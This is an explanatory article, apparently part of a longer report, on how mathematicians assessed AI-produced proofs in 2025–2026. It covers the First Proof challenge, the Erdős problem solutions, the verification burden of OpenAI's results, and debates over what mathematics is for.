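First Proof took no funding for its first round. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given it unrestricted donations, which help pay for writing the problems and grading the answers but not for the editors. The referees do not know which system wrote each answer. Several people who have commented on AI mathematics also had a stake in the second round, including Mehtaab Sawhney, who supplied the prompt for OpenAI's entry, and Tao, who was a principal investigator on an entry from the University of California, Los Angeles.

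In August, Tao wrote that Thomas Bloom's website had dozens of AI-generated submissions. He thought many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to check and vouch for them. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to do this themselves.

OpenAI's release of 372 results in October was larger still. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Besides the three proofs OpenAI withdrew, 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. At the June referees' rate, reading the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof would take about 320 working days, and more if the papers are long.

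### What mathematicians made of the Erdős results

Most of the best-known early judgements come from Scientific American's February 2026 article, which reported about 100 solved problems. Greg Brockman of OpenAI announced a further solution.

| Person | Judgement in early 2026 | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Mehtaab Sawhney, Columbia University | AI will change mathematics, which is "really exciting" | On leave to work for OpenAI |
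| Andrew Sutherland, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Language models are now useful research assistants | None reported |
| Daniel Litt, University of Toronto | Some people online have vastly overhyped every individual result | None reported |
| Carlo Pagano, co-author of the Aletheia study | The Erdős problems are "not great in some sense" as a test | Had just started a joint position at Google DeepMind |
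| Greg Brockman | Another problem has been solved | OpenAI executive |

Sawhney, Sutherland and Litt could all be right, because they were addressing different things. Sawhney was predicting the future, Sutherland was describing a tool he used, and Litt was objecting to how people had publicized the results. Brockman's announcement added to the count but did not address how hard or original the solution was, which is what Litt and Pagano cared about.

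Pagano's criticism carries some weight because it applies to his own research, and he made it the same week he joined the company behind that research. He wanted tests on problems "of broader interest". The 68 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom later used address part of his objection, since Bloom chose them for interest as well as difficulty. First Proof addresses another part by covering fields in which Erdős did little work.

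### Disagreements about facts

Mathematicians disagreed about how much the tools speed up research. Sutherland thought that colleagues who had tried only earlier models underestimated the new ones. Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that better literature search probably raised a mathematician's productivity by no more than a percent or two, because finding papers is not the main bottleneck. He suspected that people were overestimating how much an enjoyable new tool helped them. Both relied mostly on their own experience, and Litt pointed out that few people had tried to measure the effect rigorously. He also noted that the models were much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory than in some other fields, so users in different fields could honestly reach different conclusions.

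Litt also said the open problems AI had solved by then were at the level of an easy or medium International Mathematical Olympiad question, which a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. Problem #397, which closely matched a Chinese olympiad selection question, supports this view. Problem #281 fits less well because its proof used ergodic theory, which is not on the olympiad syllabus.

People agreed on the score in First Proof's early results but reacted differently because they had started with different expectations. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were "in shock" at what the models could do, while Kevin Barreto was "somewhat disappointed".

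Some early judgements soon went out of date. In February, three months before the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". Litt became more favorable as the results improved. In March he said that the First Proof performance was better than he had expected, and he later rated the solution to #1196 and the unit distance result above earlier AI solutions. These judgements were about new results, so they do not show that he had been wrong about the January solutions.

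### Disagreements about what mathematics is for

Better tests would not settle every dispute. Abouzaid, Blumberg and their co-authors argue that most of the important work in modern research is working out the question and building a framework for answering it. In their example, the Poincaré conjecture, Grigori Perelman's proof was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way of making them change over time. On this view, solving an Erdős problem is a modest achievement even if the proof is entirely original, because Erdős had already supplied the question.

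Litt values understanding most. In an essay prompted by First Proof, he imagined a library that contains every possible proof, all written by AI. Mathematicians there could never prove anything new, but he thought they would be thrilled and start reading immediately. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he told Howlett. People who do mathematics mainly for the satisfaction of solving a problem first would presumably lose much more.

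Tao is less relaxed. He fears that AI companies will pursue the number of solved problems because it is easy to advertise, and that other goals of mathematics will suffer, such as developing theories, training students and understanding the world. In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of them all. In his view, a result has fully contributed only when other mathematicians have absorbed it and it has become part of the standard theory.

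Kevin Buzzard thinks a proof can be acceptable even if no single person understands all of it. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, "and that's fine". He also noted that people were very upset when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, but that the proof is now in textbooks. In his example, however, at least one author understands each part of the paper, which may not be true of some of the AI-written proofs waiting on Bloom's website.
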